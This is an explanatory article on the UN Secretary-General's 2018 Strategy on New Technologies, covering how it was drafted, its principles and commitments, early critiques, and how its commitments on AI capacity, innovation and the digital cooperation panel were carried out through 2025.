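# The UN Secretary-General's 2018 Strategy on New Technologies

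## How the strategy came to be written, 2017 to September 2018

António Guterres issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, an internal plan, in September 2018, his second year as Secretary-General. The nineteen-page plan sets out how the UN should use "new technologies", such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology, blockchain and robotics, in its own work, and how it should help governments deal with them. It consists of five principles and four commitments for 2018 and 2019. It is meant to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015, and to keep the use of new technologies in line with the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international law.

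### An internal plan and its reach

Guterres issued the strategy as the UN's chief administrative officer, which is how Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General* describes his post. It is not a treaty or a resolution of the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The UN library's entry for the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies* (2018) has no document symbol, the code (A/RES/72/242, for instance) that identifies official UN papers. Guterres claimed no new powers, writing that work on new technologies was a necessary part of carrying out what member states had already asked of the UN, and "not a new mandate".

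Guterres's power to carry out such a plan varies across the UN system, which consists of the Secretariat and a large number of funds, programmes and specialized agencies. He can direct the Secretariat, whose staff work under him, but not the International Labour Organization (ILO) or the World Health Organization, which have their own governing bodies. He coordinates with them through the Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), which he chairs and which, by its own count, brings together 31 heads of organizations. A CEB committee, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), prepares common policy. Margaret Chan, its chair in March 2017, described it as the think tank of the UN system, according to the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-third session* (2017).

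In September 2017 Guterres launched an earlier strategy, on gender parity, with targets for the entire UN system. Each organization remained responsible for carrying it out, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB)'s *Summary of deliberations* (2018), and UN-Women monitored the organizations outside the Secretariat. The strategy on new technologies is no more binding. An agency head who ignored it would have faced awkward questions at the next CEB meeting, but probably few other consequences.

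Guterres had no authority over governments. He wrote in the strategy that governments and their societies have the primary responsibility for deciding how to handle new technologies. In *Remarks to Turtle Bay Security Roundtable*, Guterres (2018) had already told diplomats in New York that the UN would help where it could, but that leadership on ideas and implementation "must naturally come from the membership".

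### The meetings of 2017

Guterres became chair of the CEB when he took office in 2017, and he asked its members to consider how global "megatrends" would affect the SDGs. By the autumn the discussion had narrowed to four subjects, which the committees called "frontier technologies": artificial intelligence, cyberspace, biotechnology and new weaponry. In the strategy, Guterres traces his plan to meetings on these subjects by the HLCP in September 2017 and the CEB in November.

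The HLCP met at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva on 26 and 27 September. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, had drafted a paper on AI with 26 other entities, and members also had papers on the remaining subjects. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-Level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fourth session* (2017) shows broad support for a common UN position on AI and for "a general engagement strategy on frontier technologies". Members also broadly supported a multistakeholder panel of governments, companies, civil society and academics to advise the Secretary-General. They disagreed about creating a universal repository for sharing data and a global fund for AI. Some recalled similar projects that had failed, and several worried about privacy and security or about adding another global fund to the many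 that existed.

Six weeks later, on 8 and 9 November, the heads of the organizations discussed the matter at a retreat in Manhasset, outside New York City. They wanted the UN to be an "ethical voice" and Guterres to be a visible advocate, but they also cautioned against stifling technologies still in their infancy. At the end of the retreat, Guterres proposed developing a road map with an external and an internal half, and the CEB agreed. The external half included advocacy by Guterres, further studies by the HLCP, a plan to help states with the effects on peace and security, and possibly a high-level panel of experts, "in consultation with Member States". The internal half concerned the UN's own use of the technologies. This proposal outlined much of what Guterres published ten months later.

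Member states were also taking up the issue separately. In 2017 Mexico gathered a group of countries interested in what it called exponential technological change. In October it put forward a draft resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in December as resolution 72/242. The Assembly acknowledged that the effects of rapid technological change on sustainable development "are not fully understood", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2017). It asked two existing bodies to study those effects: the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, a UN arrangement for applying science to the SDGs, and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

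Guterres cites the resolution in the strategy, among recommendations that UN entities should help to meet, but the strategy did not originate with it. The HLCP had backed an engagement strategy before Mexico tabled its draft. According to Mexico's account in a UN Chronicle article (United Nations, 2018), the resolution gave its special mandates to the two bodies just named. The Assembly first suggested that the Secretary-General work new technologies into the Secretariat's business in a second resolution, 73/17 of 26 November 2018, after he had published the strategy.

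### What worried the UN

The most frequent concern in the records of 2017 was that governments were not in charge of the new technologies. HLCP members noted that non-state actors were developing and introducing them, sometimes with little regard to whether governments could regulate them or protect their citizens. Fabrizio Hochschild, the Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination in Guterres's office, later compared this with earlier technologies in a UN Chronicle article (United Nations, 2018). He wrote that governments had run the early work on atomic energy and space flight, and that policy had kept pace better, with states agreeing the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Legislators found it harder to keep up when private companies were in the lead. He also pointed to Myanmar, where UN investigators had described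 how social media fed hatred and ethnic violence.

Inequality came up almost as often. HLCP members saw power and profits concentrating in a few countries, and in very few hands within them. CEB members worried most about the least developed countries, but thought these countries might also gain the most if they could skip older technologies.

Anja Kaspersen of the UN's disarmament office told the HLCP that AI, cyberspace and biotechnology had already been weaponized and that civilian technologies were being put to military use without adequate safeguards. Guterres devoted most of his speech of 23 March 2018, at an event hosted by Japan's mission to the UN, to the same subject. He said that new weapons might let armies fight from further away and at higher speed, and that nobody had examined how this could affect escalation. He also warned that a cyberattack on the command system for nuclear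 weapons could lead to an accident or a miscalculation, and that terrorists could acquire some of the new tools. All this was happening, he said, while the major powers had little confidence in one another.

The UN's leaders were also uneasy about their own organization. HLCP members warned against assuming that the UN would "be automatically called upon" to help govern AI, since companies were driving its development. Kaspersen added that the UN first had to retrain its staff and put its own data in order. In January 2018 Guterres had offered the UN as a platform where states could meet companies and scientists. His speech on the year's priorities listed technology among 12 areas of concern, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2018). In March he told the audience at the Japanese event that he was working with colleagues across the UN system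 on how to use new technologies and address their risks, and that there was "still a long way to go".

In *6 ways to ensure AI and new tech works*, published on the World Economic Forum's site in July 2018, Muggah and Kavanagh judged that member states had limited appetite for major new agendas and that some large donors were retreating. This helps to explain why the Secretary-General chose an internal plan, which did not need the states' agreement as a treaty or a new mandate would have.

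### The draft, the panel and the published text

The first firm evidence of the strategy comes from the HLCP's next session, in New York on 9 and 10 April 2018. Ayaka Suzuki, of Guterres's executive office, outlined a strategy that was "currently under development", according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fifth session* (2018). She listed five principles and four areas for action, which match those in the published text and appear in the same order, so the strategy's basic structure was in place at least five months before publication.

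At the start of May the CEB met in London and devoted one of the meeting's three segments to innovation within the UN system. At the same time, Guterres issued a report on new technologies for the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of member states. He announced in it that he had "initiated an internal strategy" after consultations across the UN system, as IISD (2018) reported, so governments knew about the strategy by the spring.

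Muggah and Kavanagh then described a "soon-to-be-released" strategy and a "soon-to-be-announced" panel under a famous entrepreneur and a leading philanthropist. On 12 July Guterres announced the panel, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Jack Ma and Melinda Gates; Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018) reprints the press release. The announcement followed about a year of consultations with industry, civil society and more than 120 member states, according to UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology*. Guterres mentions consultations on the strategy only within the UN system.

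The strategy came out in September. The exact day is uncertain, but it was no later than the 18th, when a cataloguer at the United Nations library viewed the online copy. In the strategy, Guterres writes, "As a first step I will establish a High-Level Panel of leaders", and later, "I will launch a High-Level Panel", although he had already done so two months before. On 25 September he told the General Assembly, "in July I established a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation", as quoted in Digital Watch's *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General* (2021).

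Someone probably wrote those two sentences before 12 July, and nobody corrected them. At least some of the text must have been written or revised later, because elsewhere Guterres uses the panel's full official name when he says that he "may consider" appointing a Technology Envoy, a senior official for technology, after the panel has done its work. In the corresponding sentence on the strategy's web page, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, he undertakes to explore appointing an envoy "as a first step" and doesn't mention waiting for the panel.

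The web page has no date, so the order of the two versions can only be inferred. The strategy that Muggah and Kavanagh described in July advocated both an envoy and the creation of an innovation lab. In the published document, the lab already exists ("I have established") and the envoy is only a possibility for later. This suggests that editors started from an earlier draft, close to the web page, then updated the passage on the lab and softened the one on the envoy but overlooked the panel. They could conceivably have left the panel in the future tense on purpose, but it is hard to see what anyone would have gained by it.

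Suzuki's briefing shows that the work was well under way by April, but none of this evidence establishes when drafting began. The slip in tense also does not explain the gap between July and September, which could have come from internal clearance, design work or a wish to publish just before the Assembly's annual debate.

The panel and the strategy came out of the same discussions, and the panel came first. The HLCP had supported both an expert panel and an engagement strategy at its September 2017 meeting, and the CEB had put a possible panel into its road map that November. The strategy's tense also misleads on this point, and anyone who reads the strategy alone would think it produced the panel. Daniel Forti of the International Peace Institute, writing in The Global Observatory in the month of the strategy's publication, correctly listed the July panel among the efforts that the strategy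 followed.

### Who prepared it

The strategy is written in the first person and signed by Guterres, but several people and offices worked on it. He says a small New Technology Reference Group played "an integral part in the design", but doesn't name its members. Forti called the group newly created. Its formal role in following up the strategy was new, but the group itself seems to have existed earlier, since it had helped to design the strategy.

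Guterres assigned coordination of the strategy's implementation to the Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit in his office, under Hochschild, the Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination. Hochschild presented the strategy to member states at an informal briefing on 18 October 2018 as the UN system's first internal strategy on new technologies, according to IISD (2018). It is reasonable to infer that his team also helped draft the strategy, given its role in implementation and the April briefing by Suzuki, who also worked in the executive office.

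Camino Kavanagh, co-author of the July article, is the one outside contributor known by name. She was a consultant or adviser to the executive office and supported the strategy's development, according to her biography at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Her article is therefore good evidence of what the draft contained that summer, but weaker as an independent opinion. Even so, she and Muggah did not oversell the plan, writing that it would "not fundamentally change the game".

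## What the strategy says: five principles and four commitments

Guterres says the strategy's goal is to define how the UN system will support the use of new technologies for the SDGs and help keep those technologies in line with the UN's values. Read literally, he met this goal by publishing the strategy, because defining the UN's role doesn't require anything outside the UN to change. Liu Zhenmin, the UN's head of economic and social affairs, described the strategy more plainly in *Introduction of Report of the Secretary-General on the 2018 ECOSOC main theme* (2018) as "an internal call to action" to increase awareness and knowledge of new technologies and related skills. His description fits most of the rest of the strategy.

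### The five principles

Under the first principle, "protect and promote global values", the UN's work on technology must rest on the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the SDGs, with equality and equity at their heart. The UN would therefore apply obligations that states had already accepted rather than draft a new code of ethics. Guterres gives no guidance on hard cases. One appears in a photo on the UN's web page about the strategy, which shows a Syrian refugee in Jordan's Zaatari camp having an iris scan before queuing for winter cash assistance. Such a scan may help aid reach the right person, but it also takes biometric data from someone who can hardly refuse. Guterres lists privacy among the areas where the UN will have to reconcile interests but doesn't explain how.

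Under the principle of inclusion and transparency, Guterres wants the UN to be a trusted venue where governments, companies, academics and civil society make "collective choices" about technology in the open, with a significant role for young people. The third principle is partnership. Private companies are responsible for much of the progress in technology, so the UN has to work with them to learn about it. Guterres seems to have applied these principles while preparing the strategy. He mentions only consultations across the UN system, but Liu told the Economic and Social Council that they had been both internal and external. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which has worked with the UN on crisis technology since 2008, says that it met a UN steering group in February 2018 and that many of the strategy's recommendations had come up at that meeting.

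The fourth principle, to build on existing capabilities and mandates, states that this work is "not a new mandate". A mandate, in UN usage, is a task that member states have given the organization, usually in a resolution. The assurance mattered because some governments were wary of a larger UN role. In May 2018 the United States (2018) dissociated itself from a passage in a draft UN resolution on the information society because it appeared to treat the ownership of technology as a concern to be addressed. IISD's *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance* (2018) reports that at the General Assembly's meetings on 18 October, Switzerland asked for an innovation-friendly approach to regulation, and India wanted a "serious discussion" of whether some areas needed international governance at all. But Turkey and South Korea thought the UN should establish good models for national regulation,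 and Cuba wanted financial commitments from developed countries.

The phrase kept Guterres out of that argument, though it probably also made it harder for him to ask member states for new money, since the task was not new. The point is easy to get wrong. The list of principles at the front of the Chinese version, the United Nations' *联合国秘书长的新技术战略* (2018), mistranslates the fourth principle as roughly "develop capabilities, expand mandates", although the body of the text has the correct meaning.

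The last principle is to "be humble and continue to learn". Guterres concedes that many people in industry, and some governments, do not see the UN as an obvious partner on technology. UN staff should therefore admit what they don't know and learn from failed experiments. He also calls the strategy a "living document" that should change as the UN learns.

### The four commitments

Guterres makes the commitments for himself and for "other UN system leaders", many of whom he cannot direct.

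Commitment 1 concerns the UN's own skills. Guterres writes that some parts of the UN system already use machine learning and robotics while others are stuck in the 20th century. He will ask UN leaders to encourage staff at all levels to learn about new technologies. The UN will look for ways to improve training, including staff exchanges, and to recruit people with digital skills faster. Senior managers will be accountable for whether they adopt new technology.

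The HLCP is to study the future of employment and of food security during 2018. This commitment added little, because the committee had already started on both subjects. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), the ILO and 12 other entities had written an outline for a UN strategy on work by April. The Innovation Lab in Guterres's executive office also existed before he published the strategy. Its job is to promote innovation in the Secretariat and arrange regular exchanges with outside inventors, but it has no authority to coordinate what other UN entities do. Guterres also promises to expand the UN Innovation Network, in which UN organizations share experience, so that it can help them with matters such as funding and procurement and advise the CEB.

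Under Commitment 2, on understanding, advocacy and dialogue, Guterres intends to use speeches and consultations to prepare leaders for issues such as the effect of automation on jobs and the ethics of synthetic biology and geo-engineering. He will listen to young people in particular and work with the UN Young Leaders group. He will explore how the UN can give more support to women who start technology companies and bring more of them into its forums. The UN will also change its communications to reach people on the platforms and in the languages they use. The commitment also covers the possible Technology Envoy.

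The third commitment, "Supporting dialogue on normative and cooperation frameworks", comes closest to what people now call AI governance. "Normative" refers here to shared rules and standards, whether or not they are legally binding. Besides the digital cooperation panel, Guterres promises:

- to encourage states to carry out the peace and security norms they have already agreed, and to help them find out what is holding them back;
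- to consult on how the UN could be a platform for security threats from new technologies that no existing instrument covers;
- to direct UN entities to explore further support for earlier agreements, among them the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, and better use of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's open meeting on internet policy;
- to encourage more analysis of the technology norms that already exist across the UN's work.

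This commitment includes no proposal for a new rule, treaty or regulator. UN officials had been bolder in private. In September 2017, members of the HLCP said that the UN should not shy away from supporting international regulation where necessary, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. When Suzuki outlined the draft in April 2018, the commitment was about "supporting the development of a normative cooperation framework". By September 2018, it was about supporting dialogue. The April wording comes from meeting minutes, and the note-taker may have compressed what Suzuki said, but a change from developing a framework to discussing frameworks would fit the caution about mandates.

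Commitment 4 is to help governments build capacity. Guterres argues that countries with unequal skills will not agree on solutions that they all consider fair and can all carry out. UN leaders will speed up efforts to give all member states equal access to the UN's information on new technologies. After a "thorough stocktaking" of what the UN can already do, Guterres will explore joint UN support for national policy and legislation. UN Country Teams, which bring together the UN organizations working in a country, will look for ways to help more with national technology strategies, including emergency response systems for computer networks.

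### How firm the promises are

The United Nations text contains promises of very different strength, and the verbs are the best guide to them.

| Wording | What it applies to | What an outsider could check later |
|---|---|---|
| "I have established" | The Innovation Lab | Whether the lab exists and what it has done |
| "I will establish", "I will launch" | The digital cooperation panel, which Guterres had already announced | Whether the panel met and reported |
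| "I will organize" | A quarterly meeting with country offices | How many meetings took place |
| "will be expanded" | The UN Innovation Network | Whether it grew or took on new tasks, though Guterres sets no size |
| "I will encourage", "I will increase" | Analysis of norms; work with existing security instruments | Little, because there is no starting figure |
| "will explore", "will seek ways" | Staff training, recruitment, support for women entrepreneurs, joint help with legislation | Almost nothing, since exploring can end without action |
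| "may consider" | The Technology Envoy | Nothing |

The commitment on a Technology Envoy is weak. Guterres wrote only that he "may consider" appointing an envoy, who would help the UN system deal with the technology industry. He could decide against the appointment or never consider it at all.

The official French and Chinese translations word the promise of an envoy differently from both the English text and the firmer version on the web page. In the summary of the French text, the United Nations' *Stratégie du Secrétaire général en matière de nouvelles technologies* (2018), Guterres may consider naming an envoy to advise him and follow initiatives on his behalf. Those duties resemble the ones on the web page, and he does not have to wait for the panel. In the Chinese summary, he may consider the appointment "as a first step", but in light of the panel's work. The translators probably worked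 from drafts that mixed older and newer wording, which would mean that editors weakened the promise in several stages. Later in the French text, the envoy will "follow" the panel's proceedings, apparently because the translator misread the English word "following".

The strategy's published English text contains no promise to appoint an envoy, but Guterres later appointed one, as the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* announced.

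The strategy has no budget and, unlike the 2017 gender parity strategy, no numerical targets. Its deadlines are loose. The commitments cover 2018 and 2019, the HLCP's studies are planned for 2018, and Guterres intends to begin his public advocacy in "the coming months". In July, Muggah and Kavanagh had called the plans good news, provided that the UN had "the capacity and resources to deliver". The published text does not give enough information to judge whether it did. In December, Hochschild wrote in a United Nations magazine that the commitments had since become 24 action points, which an internal working group was to deliver within 12 months.

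### What Guterres wrote about AI

The strategy lists AI alongside edited genomes, stateless currencies and private space travel, and has no separate chapter on it. Guterres usually pairs a benefit with a harm. Automation, AI and robotics could bring economic growth, but they can also add to unemployment and widen inequality within and between countries. Neural networks may bring instant translation but also "learn and amplify our biases". Guterres asks how societies should support people who lose their jobs to new technology, but does not suggest an answer.

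The Secretary-General writes that decisions shaping daily life are increasingly made in software rather than in laws, and by scientists and innovators in private settings rather than by elected officials. The technologies are being developed mostly in a few countries and organizations. For him, the overriding question for the UN is how to make sure that people are heard when a technology may significantly affect them, even if its developers are on the other side of the world and its effects are not yet evident.

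Guterres doesn't mention the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, or that one could cause a catastrophic accident. He comes closest when he refers generally to "unintended negative consequences" and remarks that some new technologies inspire fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already told UN delegates that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was an existential risk to humanity, as Gizmodo Australia reported. In September 2017, the HLCP had described autonomous systems capable of "self-cognition and self-optimization" as an immediate reality, a considerable overstatement at the time, but its members were concerned with inequality, accountability and weapons.

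Two months after the strategy came out, Mexico's ambassador, Juan José Gómez Camacho, told the UN General Assembly that new technologies, and AI in particular, were "an evolutionary and existential challenge for humankind" (*40th plenary meeting*, 2018). He was introducing a resolution on the SDGs and did not explain the word "existential", so he may not have meant extinction.

The strategy also omits autonomous weapons, which is harder to explain because new weaponry was one of the four subjects from which it grew. The ICT4Peace Foundation noted that the UN's work on AI, lethal autonomous weapons and cybersecurity was integral to the strategy, although Guterres had not explicitly flagged it. The foundation is right about weapons but only partly right about cybersecurity. Guterres spends a paragraph on how hard it is to attribute cyberattacks and how this tempts states and criminals to attack,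 but he leaves out the groups of government experts that had been negotiating norms for states' conduct in cyberspace. Readers could not have learned from the strategy that the UN was already working on autonomous weapons, though an internal document built around the SDGs was perhaps not the obvious place for a full account of military risks.

### Monitoring and revision

Guterres gave the task of checking progress to bodies he already chaired or directed. The Executive Committee, a group of senior UN officials who advise him on decisions, would regularly review whether the UN was keeping the commitments. The CEB would give guidance and hear updates from all entities. Hochschild's planning unit would support the Executive Committee's discussions. Country-level projects would go into existing plans and reports "where appropriate".

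Guterres added quarterly sessions in which country offices would present projects directly to the UN's leaders and explain how they were using new technology and limiting its risks. His office would also work with the UN University, the UN's research and teaching organization, to set up a digital platform where outsiders could comment on how the UN should deal with them and with new technologies. The UN's public information and information technology departments would help build it. He would revise the strategy periodically based on what the UN had learned.

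The plan's weakness is that the people responsible for the commitments would also assess them. Guterres didn't promise to publish the stocktaking, and he set no date for a revised edition. The platform, the only part of the plan open to outsiders, was meant to collect ideas and would not have shown whether the UN had met its commitments.

### Daniel Forti's assessment

Forti's article in the IPI Global Observatory was the most detailed early review of the strategy. He liked the strategy's case for collective action, which he thought nobody should take for granted. He also praised the UN's willingness to learn from companies and local communities, and considered the quarterly meetings with country offices a good example of a bottom-up approach. He approved of the plans to modernize the UN's own work, noting that machine learning had already helped find patterns in interviews with peacekeepers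 for a UN report. He thought the studies of jobs and food were well chosen.

Forti interprets the strategy too generously when he credits Guterres with recognizing that the Security Council might not readily take up the security risks of new technologies. Guterres never mentions the Council in the strategy. He writes only that existing instruments and processes do not cover some of these risks.

One of Forti's four main criticisms was that Guterres paid surprisingly little attention to the digital divide between communities that have affordable, good internet access and those that don't. Guterres never uses the phrase "digital divide" in the strategy or discusses the price or quality of connections, even though HLCP members had spoken of a widening digital divide in the meeting on which he says he built the strategy. The criticism is correct about internet access, but it would be unfair to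 extend it to inequality in general, because that is one of his three central questions and all of commitment 4 is about gaps between countries.

Forti also observed that Guterres makes the benefits of technology depend on agreement about principles and responsibilities, when no such agreement exists. Countries differ on who owns information, how much privacy people should have, and how to weigh individual liberty against collective security. Guterres offers dialogue and the digital cooperation panel but does not settle these questions. He probably could not have, since the decisions belong to governments. But he also did not name the main disagreements or state the UN's own view of them, though he could have.

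The complaint about the Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT) is easy to confirm. OICT runs the Secretariat's technology, and Guterres was reforming it at the time, yet the strategy mentions it only once, as helping with the feedback platform. Forti also found the strategy's link to the wider management and staffing reforms unclear. Guterres describes the strategy as part of those reforms, but only in a few general sentences. Forti wanted staff to have room to "fail constructively", and the fifth principle comes close to allowing this. But Guterres does not explain how managers who must answer for adopting new technology would be treated if their experiments failed.

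Finally, Forti wanted a detailed map of the UN's existing technology projects, on which the Executive Committee and the CEB could base their stocktaking. The strategy contains only examples, such as a corridor in Malawi for testing humanitarian drones and an app in Zambia that connects farmers with buyers. The stocktaking promised under commitment 4 would provide part of this map, but it concerns help to governments, not the UN's own use of technology.

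A partial inventory did exist, however. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *CEB Survey on Frontier Issues* (2017) collected 287 descriptions of their work from 48 entities. Thirty-one of them reported 60 activities related to AI, including research on the future of work, chatbots for refugees, and data analysis for monitoring the nuclear test ban. Just over half of the AI activities had the equivalent of three full-time staff or fewer. The survey describes itself as not exhaustive but probably the most complete picture available. The survey was 11 months old when Guterres published the strategy, which does not mention it.

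## How the commitments were carried out, 2018 to 2022

In the December article (United Nations, 2018), Hochschild gave only a few examples of the 24 action points: training UN staff and member states in new technologies, hiring outside technologists, and changing how the UN evaluates its senior staff to encourage innovation. The UN does not appear to have published the full list, or any account of how many points the internal working group had completed by the end of its 12 months. Finding out what became of the commitments means tracing each one separately, mostly through the records of other bodies.

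### Reviews, the platform and the innovation lab

No Executive Committee review or revised edition of the strategy seems to be public. The UN Chief Executives Board's page on new technologies links to more than 30 reports and working groups, but to no review of the strategy. The strategy's United Nations page still carried the original summary in November 2025. The committee may well have reviewed the strategy in private. It is also unclear whether country offices ever had their quarterly meetings with the UN's leaders.

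The UN University's Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New York, created an online "AI and Global Governance Platform". The university's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance* traces the platform to a mandate in the strategy and describes posts there on AI and the geopolitical order, the governance of AI, and scenarios for its future. The platform was probably not quite what Guterres had described, because it was closer to an edited blog than to the feedback channel he had promised, and it concentrated on AI rather than the whole range of new technologies. There is no sign that anything people wrote there led him to adjust the strategy.

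Hochschild described the innovation lab in the Secretary-General's office as a space to test ideas, argue for technological solutions and form partnerships with technology companies, but what it went on to do is uncertain. In 2022 UN Global Pulse, an initiative that had focused on data and AI for crisis response, took on a wider role as the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab, according to the International Association of Universities' page *UN Global Pulse/Innovations Lab*. Global Pulse may have absorbed the 2018 lab, or may only have inherited its name.

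The UN Innovation Network's *Innovation in the UN* (2019) reported that Global Pulse had built software in 2019 that uses AI to count structures in refugee settlements, and that it had co-led the group behind the first UN principles on personal data protection. The strategy's lab was not responsible for this work.

The work to expand the UN Innovation Network is better documented and came close to what Guterres had asked for. The network and the CEB's secretariat, with help from colleagues in 30 UN entities, developed a toolkit covering topics such as partnerships, office culture and evaluation. They completed it in 2019 and it is open to the public, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Innovation*. The network also ran the first innovation bootcamp for staff from different UN organizations. Participants came from 11 organizations, and several of their projects later launched.

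*Seed Scale Structure*, a University of Geneva study by i2i Hub, reports that 24 of the 63 UN entities that took part in a 2019 CEB survey had an innovation strategy. Because the figure covers only one year, it does not show whether the share was growing.

### The 2019 road map on AI capacity

The most detailed plan that UN officials linked to the strategy concerns AI in developing countries. The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) took it up in Geneva in May 2019 and published it in June as *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinated the drafting. The CEB binds its members only loosely, and the International Monetary Fund opted out of endorsing the plan because of its particular mandate and legal status.

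The drafters wanted the UN to concentrate on the "bottom billion", by which they meant people in extreme poverty in low- and middle-income countries. They divided the capacity that a country needs into four layers:

- infrastructure, above all internet connections;
- data that are plentiful, representative and secure enough to train and use AI systems;
- human capital and social capabilities, from digital skills in schools to specialist researchers;
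- policy, law and human rights, including ways to keep decisions made with algorithms fair and accountable.

The drafters sorted nine commitments and 30 measures by how well the UN understood AI's effects and what to do about them. They didn't sort the actions by layer, because most serve several layers at once.

| Cluster | What the commitments cover | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty: act immediately | Infrastructure and national strategies; education and retraining; the UN's own skills | Extend broadband to the half of the world that was offline; run small AI pilot projects across several agencies |
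| Evolving knowledge: gather evidence and experiment | Wider participation; exchange of knowledge; data | Collect examples of AI policies that worked or failed; label UN data sets by quality and suitability for AI |
| High uncertainty: allow innovation within guardrails | Local AI businesses; regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision; ethics and human rights | Write toolkits for sandboxes; look for gaps in existing UN instruments |

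This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, and more careful than anything in the strategy itself. It also shows how little the UN thought it knew. Most of the first cluster is development work that the UN would have wanted to do even if AI did not exist, such as laying cables and training workers, while the safeguards specific to AI are in the last cluster. One of the plan's guiding principles, unusually sober for a document of this kind, is that UN entities should first check that AI is the right tool for a job and consider alternatives.

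The plan was weaker on delivery. It described its measures as steps that the UN system "may consider pursuing", and left priorities, metrics and the choice of agencies to a later workplan. At the HLCP's meeting in April 2019, Preetam Maloor of ITU promised a "light-touch approach", according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-seventh session* (2019). Ryan Budish of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had supplied ITU with an independent paper on the subject, urged the committee to begin collecting data immediately to establish a baseline, especially for AI's social effects. He was right, because without a baseline nobody can tell later whether capacity has grown.

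The CEB presents the plan as support for the Secretary-General's strategy, and it fits commitment 4, on helping governments. But the work behind the plan began before the strategy, though the strategy may have given it more prominence. The HLCP had been discussing AI since September 2017, and in April 2018 it agreed to draw up principles, then a common framework, then concrete actions.

The committee's work was only loosely connected to the strategy, as its October 2018 meeting in Rome shows. Guy Ryder, head of the ILO and the committee's chair, said that its work was contributing to the newly launched strategy by strengthening the UN's internal knowledge and capacity. Members then complained that parts of ITU's draft focused too much on the UN's internal capacity, according to the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-sixth session*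 (2018). They also found some measures too technical or likely to duplicate other efforts, and asked for a sharper focus on poor countries. The final version kept a commitment on the UN's own AI skills, with a note that some of it might belong to the CEB's management committee.

In April 2019 the HLCP also approved plans on the future of work and on education. Guterres had promised that the committee would study employment in 2018, and the plan on work fulfilled that promise some months late. He had also promised a study of food security, but the UN Chief Executives Board does not list a food strategy among the system-wide strategies it describes as completed in support of his strategy.

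### The working group and the count of AI projects

In October 2020 the HLCP created an inter-agency working group on AI under ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The group was meant to support the 2019 road map and the committee's work on the ethics of AI, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The road map had largely left out ethics. The group first met in March 2021, almost two years after the CEB had considered a plan whose supporters had stressed the need for immediate action.

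According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group's job was to share information, build skills within the UN system, add to existing efforts and help agencies cooperate when they train or advise governments. More than 50 UN entities joined, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The group has been the most durable of the arrangements that grew out of the road map. The HLCP set it up for a limited time, but instead of ending in 2025 it became a permanent coordination mechanism with the same two agencies as its secretariat, ITU reports.

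ITU also keeps an inventory of what UN bodies do with AI. A partnership of 38 agencies and bodies produced the 2020 edition, *UN activities on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The inventory partly meets the road map's call for annual surveys of AI knowledge and capacity across the UN system. The number of AI projects reported by the UN system rose from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

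Those figures show that AI had become a common part of UN work. They don't measure whether the projects helped anyone, and some of the rise may come from better reporting or a looser definition of AI. Each project adds one to the total, whether it is a pilot chatbot or a national early-warning system. The increase also came years after the strategy's two-year term, when interest in AI had grown almost everywhere. ITU's report describes the growth as both an opportunity and a risk, since agencies without common principles and oversight could duplicate one another's work. Participants in the discussion it describes wanted a UN-wide reporting framework by 2026. Guterres had asked the CEB to hear updates from all entities on much the same subject seven or eight years earlier.

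### The digital cooperation panel

The digital cooperation panel had a much greater lasting effect than the internal commitments. Its 20 members included ministers, entrepreneurs, human rights activists and a Nobel Prize-winning economist. A small, donor-funded secretariat supported them. One of its two directors was Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons.

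The members of the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation first met in person in New York in September 2018 and agreed on an outline. After nine months of deliberations, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, they released their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019 (UN News, *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report*). The panel made 11 recommendations in five groups: an inclusive digital economy, skills and institutions, human rights and human agency, trust and security, and global cooperation. It proposed, for instance, that every adult should have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, and that regional and global help desks should advise governments.

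In Recommendation 3C, on AI, the panel wanted designers to build autonomous systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and humans remain accountable for their use. It called for audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems meet engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other stakeholders would develop. The panel also said that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

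The last of these went beyond the strategy, which had not mentioned autonomous weapons. The rest were more concrete than Guterres's general appeal to the UN's values, because an auditor can at least ask whether a company is able to explain a decision. But the panel did not settle what would count as an adequate explanation, who would pay for and supervise the auditors, or what would happen to a system that failed.

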